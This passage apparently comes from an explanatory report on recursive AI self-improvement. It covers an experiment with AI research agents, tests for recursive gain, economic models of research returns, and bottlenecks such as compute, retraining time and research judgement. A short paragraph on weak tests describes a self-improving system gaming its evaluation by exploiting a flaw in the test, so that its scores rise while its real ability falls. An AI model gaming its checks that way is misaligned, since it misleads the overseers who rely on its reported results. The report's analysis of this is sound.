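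The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them when the results were poor. The TabPFN agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such method could. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A good researcher might have designed a stronger experiment or started again, but neither agent fundamentally changed direction after the first day.

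Criticism from AI reviewers did not help the agents either. Each agent could send its drafts to several reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to disqualify them.

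The team then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real set of changing data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left when it began testing its best idea on a larger scale. It made no new contribution either, so the failure was not limited to one model or its scaffold.

Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. The agents had to hand in a paper whether or not they had found anything, and they had much less time than the original authors. However, they spent less than half of their money, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments.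 The study is good evidence that these models could not do this kind of research alone in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about newer ones, and the team plans to repeat the test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. In 2025, researchers submitted three papers written by an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality, though. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the second rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

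The AI reviewers' verdicts suggest a possible way to train better AI researchers. If an AI could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its grades in training, just as they now use automatic tests to train better AI programmers. The experiment cannot show whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

### Does the next improvement become easier?

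A system can improve many times without becoming better at improving. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test for the difference. The existing system must help produce its successor, and the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag calls this "positive recursive gain" and uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a chain of systems in which every successor achieves it.

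For the first case, let w(q) be the least work a system needs to produce a successor that is better than itself by an amount q. The test requires:

w(q) for the successor < w(q) for its producer

The test measures each improvement against the system that made it, rather than against a common starting point. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks may be better than its predecessor and still fail the test, if getting from 50 to 60 per cent is harder for it than getting from 40 to 50 was for its predecessor.

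The work needed for an improvement of a given size cannot keep falling for ever. If it takes 100 steps at first and each generation saves at least one, the number of steps can fall at most 99 times. A longer chain of generations needs larger improvements or more information from outside. A system can also get through several rounds of improvement without being intelligent. Sunehag describes a program that searches an unsorted catalogue and keeps the groups it has sorted the entries into. Each search leaves the catalogue better organised, so the next one takes less work.

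Applied to the systems above, the test gives mixed results.

| System | Does the improvement help to make the next one? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Slightly, because it makes the next Gemini model cheaper to train | A gain of about 1%, counting Google's training process as part of the system |
| Anthropic's training-code task | No, because the faster code trains only a small test model | Fails |
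| Darwin Gödel Machine | Probably, because improved agents found changes that the first agent did not | Unproven, because the full run cost more |
| Hyperagents | Yes, in the transfer to mathematics grading | Passes on a small scale, but not as a long chain |
| Agents in the NeurIPS experiment | No, because they did not produce a useful research result | Fails |

The DGM result also includes a more direct sign of recursive gain. About 51 per cent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every change. Improved agents were therefore less likely to break the agents they produced. But the test requires measuring how much work each successive generation needed for an equal improvement, and nobody measured this.

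Weco, an AI company, described its AIDE² system in July 2026 as the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. An outer program changes the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter, tests the changes on separate benchmarks and keeps the ones that improve the score. This makes the experimenter better, but the gain would be recursive only if the improved experimenter then helped to improve itself and did so more efficiently than before.

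After their early trials, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold that their research agents used. The model drew broad conclusions from single cases and rewrote rules throughout the software without fixing the main problems. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that no system in use has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

In a company that develops AI, the result of the test can depend on whether it measures human work or computation. Suppose that one improvement takes 40 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 hours of computation, and that the company can supply 8 hours of researchers' time and 500 hours of computation a day. The researchers' work takes five days and the computation takes two, so the project takes at least five days. If the next improvement of equal size takes only 16 hours of researchers' time but 1,500 hours of computation, it can be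 ready in three days. Progress has become faster and the company passes the test for human work, but it fails the test for computation because the second improvement took 50% more.

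## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fizzles out

Better AI makes research more productive, but each discovery leaves harder problems for the next round. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Economists studied this question for other kinds of research long before AI could write code, and several have adapted their models to AI laboratories. These models give a condition for acceleration that researchers can test, although the data are still poor.

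### Elasticity and the Jones model

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory makes discoveries 0.6 per cent faster with 1 per cent more researchers, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.6. A constant elasticity acts as an exponent, so doubling the researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

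In 1995, the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published what became a standard model of research. Applied to AI, it describes algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure efficiency by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. By this measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

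The philosopher Toby Ord uses the Jones model as a starting point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which researchers improve it, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

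If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 43 per cent each time efficiency doubles, unless the laboratory hires more researchers. To keep growth steady, it needs about 2.5 times as many for every doubling. Bloom and his co-authors found this kind of pattern in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine.

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, measures the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers also doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. In the example above, the returns are 0.75, so doubling the staff eventually makes the software about 68 per cent more efficient.

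The model changes once AI supplies the researchers. A more efficient AI gets more work out of the same chips, so Ord treats the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency. If this labour replaces all human labour and computing power stays fixed, the exponent of A becomes 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1. Each improvement then adds enough AI researchers to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next one. The equation covers only growth in the amount of labour, so a system that also became more intelligent could do better than it predicts.

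### From efficiency to capability and back

Cunningham and colleagues put capability into the loop. In their model, an improvement in efficiency affects later research in two ways. It directly makes further improvements easier or harder to find. It also produces a more capable model from the same amount of training, and that model helps to find the next improvements. They add the two effects together:

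total elasticity = a + (b × c)

- a is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and capability stays the same. In the Jones model it is 1 − β.
- b is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.
- c is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when capability rises by 1 per cent.

Progress speeds up by itself if the total is above 1. The growth rate of efficiency is the rate of new improvements divided by the efficiency already achieved, so it rises only if the rate of new improvements grows proportionally faster than efficiency does.

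If a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, for example, the total elasticity is 0.7. Better AI does speed up the search for improvements, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency still lowers the growth rate by 0.3 per cent. For growth to accelerate, c would have to rise above 1.4. A laboratory's progress could therefore slow even if it had a working feedback loop that its engineers relied on every day.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration, a total elasticity above 1, assumes that outside inputs stay fixed. AI has improved quickly while companies were hiring more researchers and increasing training compute (the computing power used to train a model), so a steep rise in test scores doesn't by itself show that the condition is met.

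### What the threshold does to doubling times

If the total elasticity stays at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the last. At 1, every doubling takes the same time, and at 1.5, each takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. In general, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 2^(1 − total elasticity).

| Total elasticity | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
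|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 48 | 272 | 898 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 39.7 |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. That takes about 75 years in the first case, ten years in the second and a little over three years in the third. In the third case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, and all those after the tenth would happen in the last five or six weeks.

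The threshold matters less over a short period than the three cases suggest. With a total elasticity of 0.9, ten doublings take about 167 months, and with 1.1 they take about 90. As with Moravec's curves, the two would be hard to distinguish from early data, so a laboratory could cross the threshold without anyone noticing for years.

### Why no real system would finish the series

In the third case the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours. Within that time, people or AI systems would have to find an improvement, test it, train a new model with it and put that model to work on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and thinks most models of self-improvement have neglected it. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but a better method of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a large model) takes months to have an effect, and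 replacing today's most advanced way of printing chips could take decades.

Equations like the one behind the table assume that every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next. Suppose instead that improvements take effect only once every three months, and that the same equation, with an elasticity of 1.5, determines the size of each one. After 42 months, when the smooth curve has already become infinite, efficiency is about 40 times its starting value. After five years it is almost 380,000 times as high as at the start. Growth still accelerates, but efficiency is finite on every date.

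Ord proves a general version of this result. Capability becomes infinite by a certain date only if the generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit in before that date, and the gains add up without limit. If the generations do shorten that quickly, even a fixed gain per generation is enough. If generation time has a minimum, capability stays finite at every date, however fast the gains grow. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets the first condition, but chip factories and training runs are unlikely to get faster without limit.

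Capability itself also has limits. Neural networks and silicon chips may each have a best possible design, and an AI may lack training data for skills that people rarely write down. Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through several stages. It would begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as machines shortened each generation, settle into much faster but steady exponential growth once generations could not get any shorter, and later level off. On this account, a forecaster who saw monthly growth rise from 10 to 20 and then 30 per cent should expect a period of extraordinary change, but not growth to infinity.

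An infinite score may even be harmless on some scales. If engineers measure an AI by the average time between its mistakes, the score becomes infinite when the AI stops making them, while its success rate on the same tasks only reaches 100 per cent. Ord uses this example to warn against reading too much into a curve that rises steeply on a narrow test.

### Past returns to software research

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research institute Epoch AI tried to estimate r from historical records. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each accepted change improves its playing strength. The researchers calculated how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran.

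Their estimate of r for Stockfish was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the effort would eventually make the program about 78 per cent more efficient, just short of the doubling in efficiency that acceleration requires. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so the true value could easily be above it. For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors had found about 0.32, and Epoch AI's own calculation gave about 0.25. Returns seem to diminish much less in software research than in research in general.

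The researchers also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Their central estimates were above 1 in all four fields, but none was statistically significant. For each field they had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers.

In their 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on these figures and concluded that, if AI automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This is compatible with the finding that past software research did not accelerate by itself. More efficient software could let the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas it does not increase the number of human researchers.

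The estimates are a weak basis for that conclusion. Testing a chess program takes computing power as well as people's time, so the Stockfish figure does not isolate the returns to labour. The computer vision data measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Neither measures how much computing power it takes to run a trained model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can deploy. Epoch AI also points out that software and hardware have improved together, and software might have progressed more slowly without better machines to run experiments on. Ho and Whitfill blame "flawed data" and flawed models for much of the disagreement among experts, and call for experiments.

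### The threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of the research. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, which allows them to rewrite their condition as a product:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

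When efficiency is growing steadily, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, efficiency was tripling each year. The staff of leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips were growing at roughly that pace, so the return is about 1.

One measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Across past models, doubling the training compute added about 4.5 points. If an efficiency gain is worth as much as the same proportional increase in computing power, raising the score by one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. Since the return to research is 1, maintaining the same growth rate after that gain takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point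 higher raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured the effect of one point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of that period. For the end, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At the threshold of 15 per cent per point, research would have become almost twelve times as productive. These percentages are logarithmic, so they compound to more than ordinary percentages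 would.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the comparison suggests the loop was not sustaining itself over this period. But 9 per cent is an average, and AI has been getting more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

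### Why the estimates disagree

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. That implies a present strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where the threshold is 1. The fourfold uplift in the earlier calculation gives 0.56, so the loop would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

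Two changes are enough to produce a gap like Naam's. The first is a smaller uplift, such as the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The second is to account for research speeding up less than engineers do, because it also needs experiments. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries came to about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' work also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only about 1.6-fold.

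The table below puts the estimates on the same scale. The second column shows the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying this figure by the return to research gives the strength of the loop.

| Assumption | Extra research effort per 1% of efficiency | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research, returns as in computer chess | 1% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
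| Fourfold uplift since February 2025 | 0.56% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift | 0.28% | 1 | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift, but researchers' work is a third of the effort | 0.19% | 1 | 0.19 |
| Twofold uplift, and researchers' work is a third of the effort | 0.09% | 1 | 0.09 |
| Fourfold uplift, and efficiency grows tenfold a year | 0.56% | 2.1 | 1.18 |

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI did all the research, so their question belongs in the first row. Cunningham and colleagues, like Naam, ask how strong the loop is now. It is therefore consistent to think that the loop is far too weak today but that full automation would make it strong enough.

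In the last row, changing the estimate of algorithmic progress is enough to reverse the result. Among the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list is one from 2026 that has efficiency growing tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of development are counted. With that figure, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent per ECI point, so 9 per cent is enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than the threefold a year they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total effort had grown much faster than they assumed, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

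The link between efficiency and capability is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that a better algorithm is worth as much as a bigger computer, but some past improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If a laboratory stopped buying chips, such improvements would eventually do little for its models. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because those were the computers they had. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms.

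The effect of better AI on research output is the most uncertain and most important figure in this calculation. Naam accepts that better data could change his conclusion and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets, which would settle some of the dispute without any experiment.

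### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes. If the number is above 1, an outbreak grows, and if it is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = potential gain × share of the gain that gets through ÷ hardening of the frontier

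The potential gain is the extra research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring. Some of it is lost on the way to the next system, for example because nobody has time to review the AI's code or because its ideas fail in testing. The hardening of the frontier is the loss of productivity as the easier discoveries run out. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 10 per cent, 60 per cent of this gain gets through, and further progress becomes 8 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect shrinks with every round. If better testing let 90 per cent of the gain through, the number would be 9/8 and the effect would grow, even though the AI was no more capable.

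Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related condition. The two conditions are equivalent when capability is measured on a logarithmic scale of efficiency. In the earlier example, the total elasticity of 0.7 was made up of 0.4 from feedback through AI and 0.3 from the direct effect, so the reproduction number is 0.4 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.57. The reproduction number is above 1 exactly when the total elasticity is.

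Burtsev's version more clearly separates fast progress from self-amplifying progress. In his basic model, adding money or human researchers speeds up both the feedback and the hardening of the frontier, so the reproduction number stays the same. A rich laboratory can therefore advance quickly with a number below 1, and progress at a small laboratory may at first look ordinary even if its number is above 1.

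The model also includes the delay before one improvement helps to make the next. However many chips and researchers a laboratory adds, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number in each delay period. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect can grow by at most 50% every six months. To go faster, a laboratory would have to shorten its development cycle, a conclusion that agrees with Ord's emphasis on generation time.

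A self-amplifying phase can also end. In Burtsev's example, the current approach to AI has a limit, and progress gets harder as researchers approach it. If the gain that gets through stays at 5 on his scale, the reproduction number starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when researchers are 60 per cent of the way to the limit, and then keeps falling. A new approach could move the limit and start another phase.

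Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts for another reason, which is that AI helps with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent. Even if it became free, the total would fall only by half, so this could at most double the software's overall efficiency.

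Estimates for a single company could miss an acceleration of the whole industry. If improvements spread between companies, as Hanson argued, an advance in one can raise productivity in another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they could, because Burtsev's method gives the pair a combined number of 1.1.

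### Full automation without acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between machines being able to do all AI research and that research speeding up without limit. They define AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Meeting this definition doesn't guarantee acceleration, which depends on how much each result helps with the next. Companies might also keep employing human researchers even when AI could replace them, because of regulation or because they were slow to reorganise.

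In the earlier example, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8. If AI replaces every researcher, the total elasticity is 1 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. Progress slows down even though no humans are involved and every generation is better than the one before, so Good's argument fails here at the step he did not support.

A loop below the threshold fizzles out in this sense, but it can still transform a field quickly. Suppose efficiency is doubling every 12 months when automation suddenly gives the laboratory a hundred times as much research labour. With λ at 0.6, progress at first becomes about 16 times faster. It then slows with every doubling, but efficiency rises a millionfold before the growth rate returns to its original level. That gain would take about seven years instead of twenty. The example ignores every limit on efficiency, so the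 millionfold gain is not a forecast.

Self-improvement can accelerate without full automation if people review and use the AI's work quickly enough. More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the loop in which AI improves algorithms, so the two kinds together could pass the threshold for acceleration even when neither does alone. The economic loops would probably be slower, because the laboratory has to wait for customers to pay and suppliers to build.

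The millionfold example also works only if more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of everything else. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether research labour and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If they are, the loop could fizzle out even if AI did all the thinking, because the additional researchers would have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

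## What can hold back automated AI research

Automated researchers might have to wait for more than computers. Training runs take months, good data may be scarce, some results are hard to check, and people may still have to decide what to study. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much one slow part of a job limits the speed of the whole.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl asked how much faster a program would run if extra processors could share only some of its work. The answer applies to any job in which one part speeds up and the rest does not:

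speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80 per cent of research work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest, so research speeds up about 3.6 times. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed five times.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantly |
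|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, the work it cannot do holds back research more than its speed does. If AI does 80 per cent of the work, raising its speed-up on that work from tenfold to a hundredfold makes research as a whole only about a third faster. With a hundredfold speed-up, raising AI's share of the work from 80 to 95 per cent more than triples the overall speed.

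The law assumes that people do the remaining 20 per cent of the work at the old pace. But AI has freed them from the other 80 per cent, and if the whole staff can share what is left, that part also goes five times faster. The maximum speed-up then rises from five times to 25. The law also assumes that the project stays the same, although a team with cheap programmers might try many more designs before choosing one.

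### Substitutes and complements

Substitutes can make up for each other's scarcity, unlike complements. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If it is zero, people can only use them in fixed proportions, like a car's body and wheels.

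A standard formula combines computing power K and research labour L into research effort:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity and γ is the weight on computing power. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies research labour while computing power stays fixed, with both inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
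|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No change | No change |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law when AI speeds up half the work. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, there is a ceiling that adding more machine researchers cannot raise.

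### Computing power for experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* puts this formula into a growth model of AI research. If the elasticity is above 1, the scarcity of computing power stops mattering in the long run, and the outcome depends on the same condition for acceleration as in the earlier growth models. If it is below 1, better software alone produces an intelligence explosion only if a fixed human staff could have produced one too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

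They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages at these companies rose while computing became much cheaper. If computers can substitute for researchers, companies should then buy much more computing power per employee. These companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which implies that computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

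The second reading of the data counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. But if its best model also takes ten times as much computing power to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

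Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations and much guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, which is a serious weakness in the second reading. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the results inconclusive, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may define research differently, and a wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody has shown that it did.

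The first reading also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried.

Ho and Whitfill later considered the borderline case, an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimated that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. If only labour grows, the returns to research shrink to a third. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below the threshold of 1. Limited computing power could therefore stop the acceleration even without a hard ceiling.

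Eth and Davidson had replied to this kind of objection in their 2025 report. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and work on things that need little computing power, such as scaffolds. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

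The first part of the reply doesn't hold if companies use better algorithms to train more capable models, because a full-size experiment then uses just as much of the available computing power as before. The argument about small experiments is better, but it fails for discoveries that only work at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such discoveries may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for the returns to software research from 1–4 to 0.5–2 because of this objection.

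Even on the pessimistic reading, in which researchers and experiments only work in fixed proportions, research can still grow as fast as the supply of chips. By one estimate, that supply grows about 3.3-fold a year. Research would then depend on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

### The time a training run takes

Any discovery that requires a new model has a long "generation time", as Ord calls it, because training a leading model takes about three months. If each generation doubled research productivity, four generations a year would raise it 16-fold, however many researchers a company had.

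The company could use some of its gains to shorten training. A rough note from the research organisation Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates that software efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled if retraining took no time, and six times with retraining. The first five doublings would make the models better at research, and the company would use the sixth to train an equally capable model in half the time. Progress would still accelerate, but each doubling of the pace would take about 20 per cent longer.

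Retraining slows progress more in more extreme scenarios, and most in forecasts where everything happens within weeks. If the pace of progress would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining means that it doubles only after two doublings of efficiency.

This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also simulates a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while a training run still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times faster than today. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the simulation. In reality, other limits would take over earlier, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

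| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Starting with a 100-day run makes the process take about three times as long, and only the most extreme assumptions bring it below ten months. The main uncertainty is whether training can keep getting shorter. Halving the computation halves the time only if the smaller job still keeps all the chips busy. Otherwise, the delay could be much longer. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better scaffolds and more efficient ways of running a finished model.

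### Data, and tests that can be trusted

Cunningham and colleagues list high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks, because better algorithms may do little for a model that has nothing new to learn from. However, they also cite a study arguing that most algorithmic progress has worked like an increase in data, by letting models learn more from the data they had. Epoch AI suggests instead that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Ho and Whitfill say that this would make them less confident in an explosion, and propose experiments that change the data and the algorithms separately.

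Data on research judgement is scarce partly because no automatic test identifies good examples of it. In mathematics, machines can generate problems and check the answers.

A weak test does the most damage when ideas are easy to generate. Suppose that one in every hundred changes an AI proposes is a real improvement, and that the test recognises 90 per cent of the real improvements but also passes 5 per cent of the useless changes. Out of 10,000 proposals, 90 real improvements and 495 useless changes pass, so only about 15 per cent of the accepted changes are real improvements. Ten times as many AI researchers would produce ten times as many of each, leaving that share unchanged. A test that still recognised 90 per cent of the real improvements but passed only one in a thousand useless changes would raise it to about 90 per cent.

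The useless changes in this example are random, but a long search can also find changes that raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The system then gets worse at its real task while its results appear to improve. In a self-improvement loop, the weakened system would design its successor.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with running models efficiently than with designing new architectures, because AI does better when results are easy to test, and the value of a new architecture may only become clear after expensive training. Some of the easily tested problems also leave limited room for improvement. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed.

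Weak tests also limit how long AI can work alone, because errors accumulate. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that a worker who is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes a 100-step project without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent reliability, the figure is 0.6 per cent. Keeping the risk of an error between checks below 20 per cent would require a check every four steps at 95 per cent reliability and every 22 steps at 99 per cent.

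The formula suggests that better AI quickly reduces the need for checks, although Liang concludes that the reduction is slow. At 99.9 per cent reliability, one check every 223 steps is enough, and each additional nine of reliability makes checks about ten times rarer. Liang also reports that each additional nine takes engineers roughly the same effort. If so, steady work would soon make checking a minor burden. This holds only if somebody can recognise an error at the check, which is often the difficult part of open-ended research.

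### Research judgement

Liang's main argument concerns decisions that no test can make. A project consists of many small decisions. AI can make the routine ones from what it already knows, but people have to make the novel ones. They also have to divide up the work, check it and correct the mistakes. If each of these tasks takes a fixed average effort per decision, then:

human effort = (novelty + checking + correction + division of work) × size of the project

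Better AI makes the terms in brackets smaller. In one of Liang's simulations, more capable and self-correcting agents reduced the human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, while the share of novel decisions stayed the same. But a project twice as large still needed twice the human effort. Effort stops growing with project size only if every term in the brackets falls to zero, which would mean the project needs no people.

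The result follows from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges, so the simulations are not evidence for it. Most of the paper's real-world evidence concerns tools from before mid-2025. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits the model better, because their agents handled the engineering but did not recognize when to start over.

Liang then applies the idea to self-improving AI. New architectures and training methods consist almost entirely of novel decisions, and each insight depends on understanding the one before, so a thousand copies of an AI would all have to wait for the same next step. Faster thinking does help, because it shortens every step. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could get through a year's worth of successive insights in less than four days if it did not have to wait for experiments.

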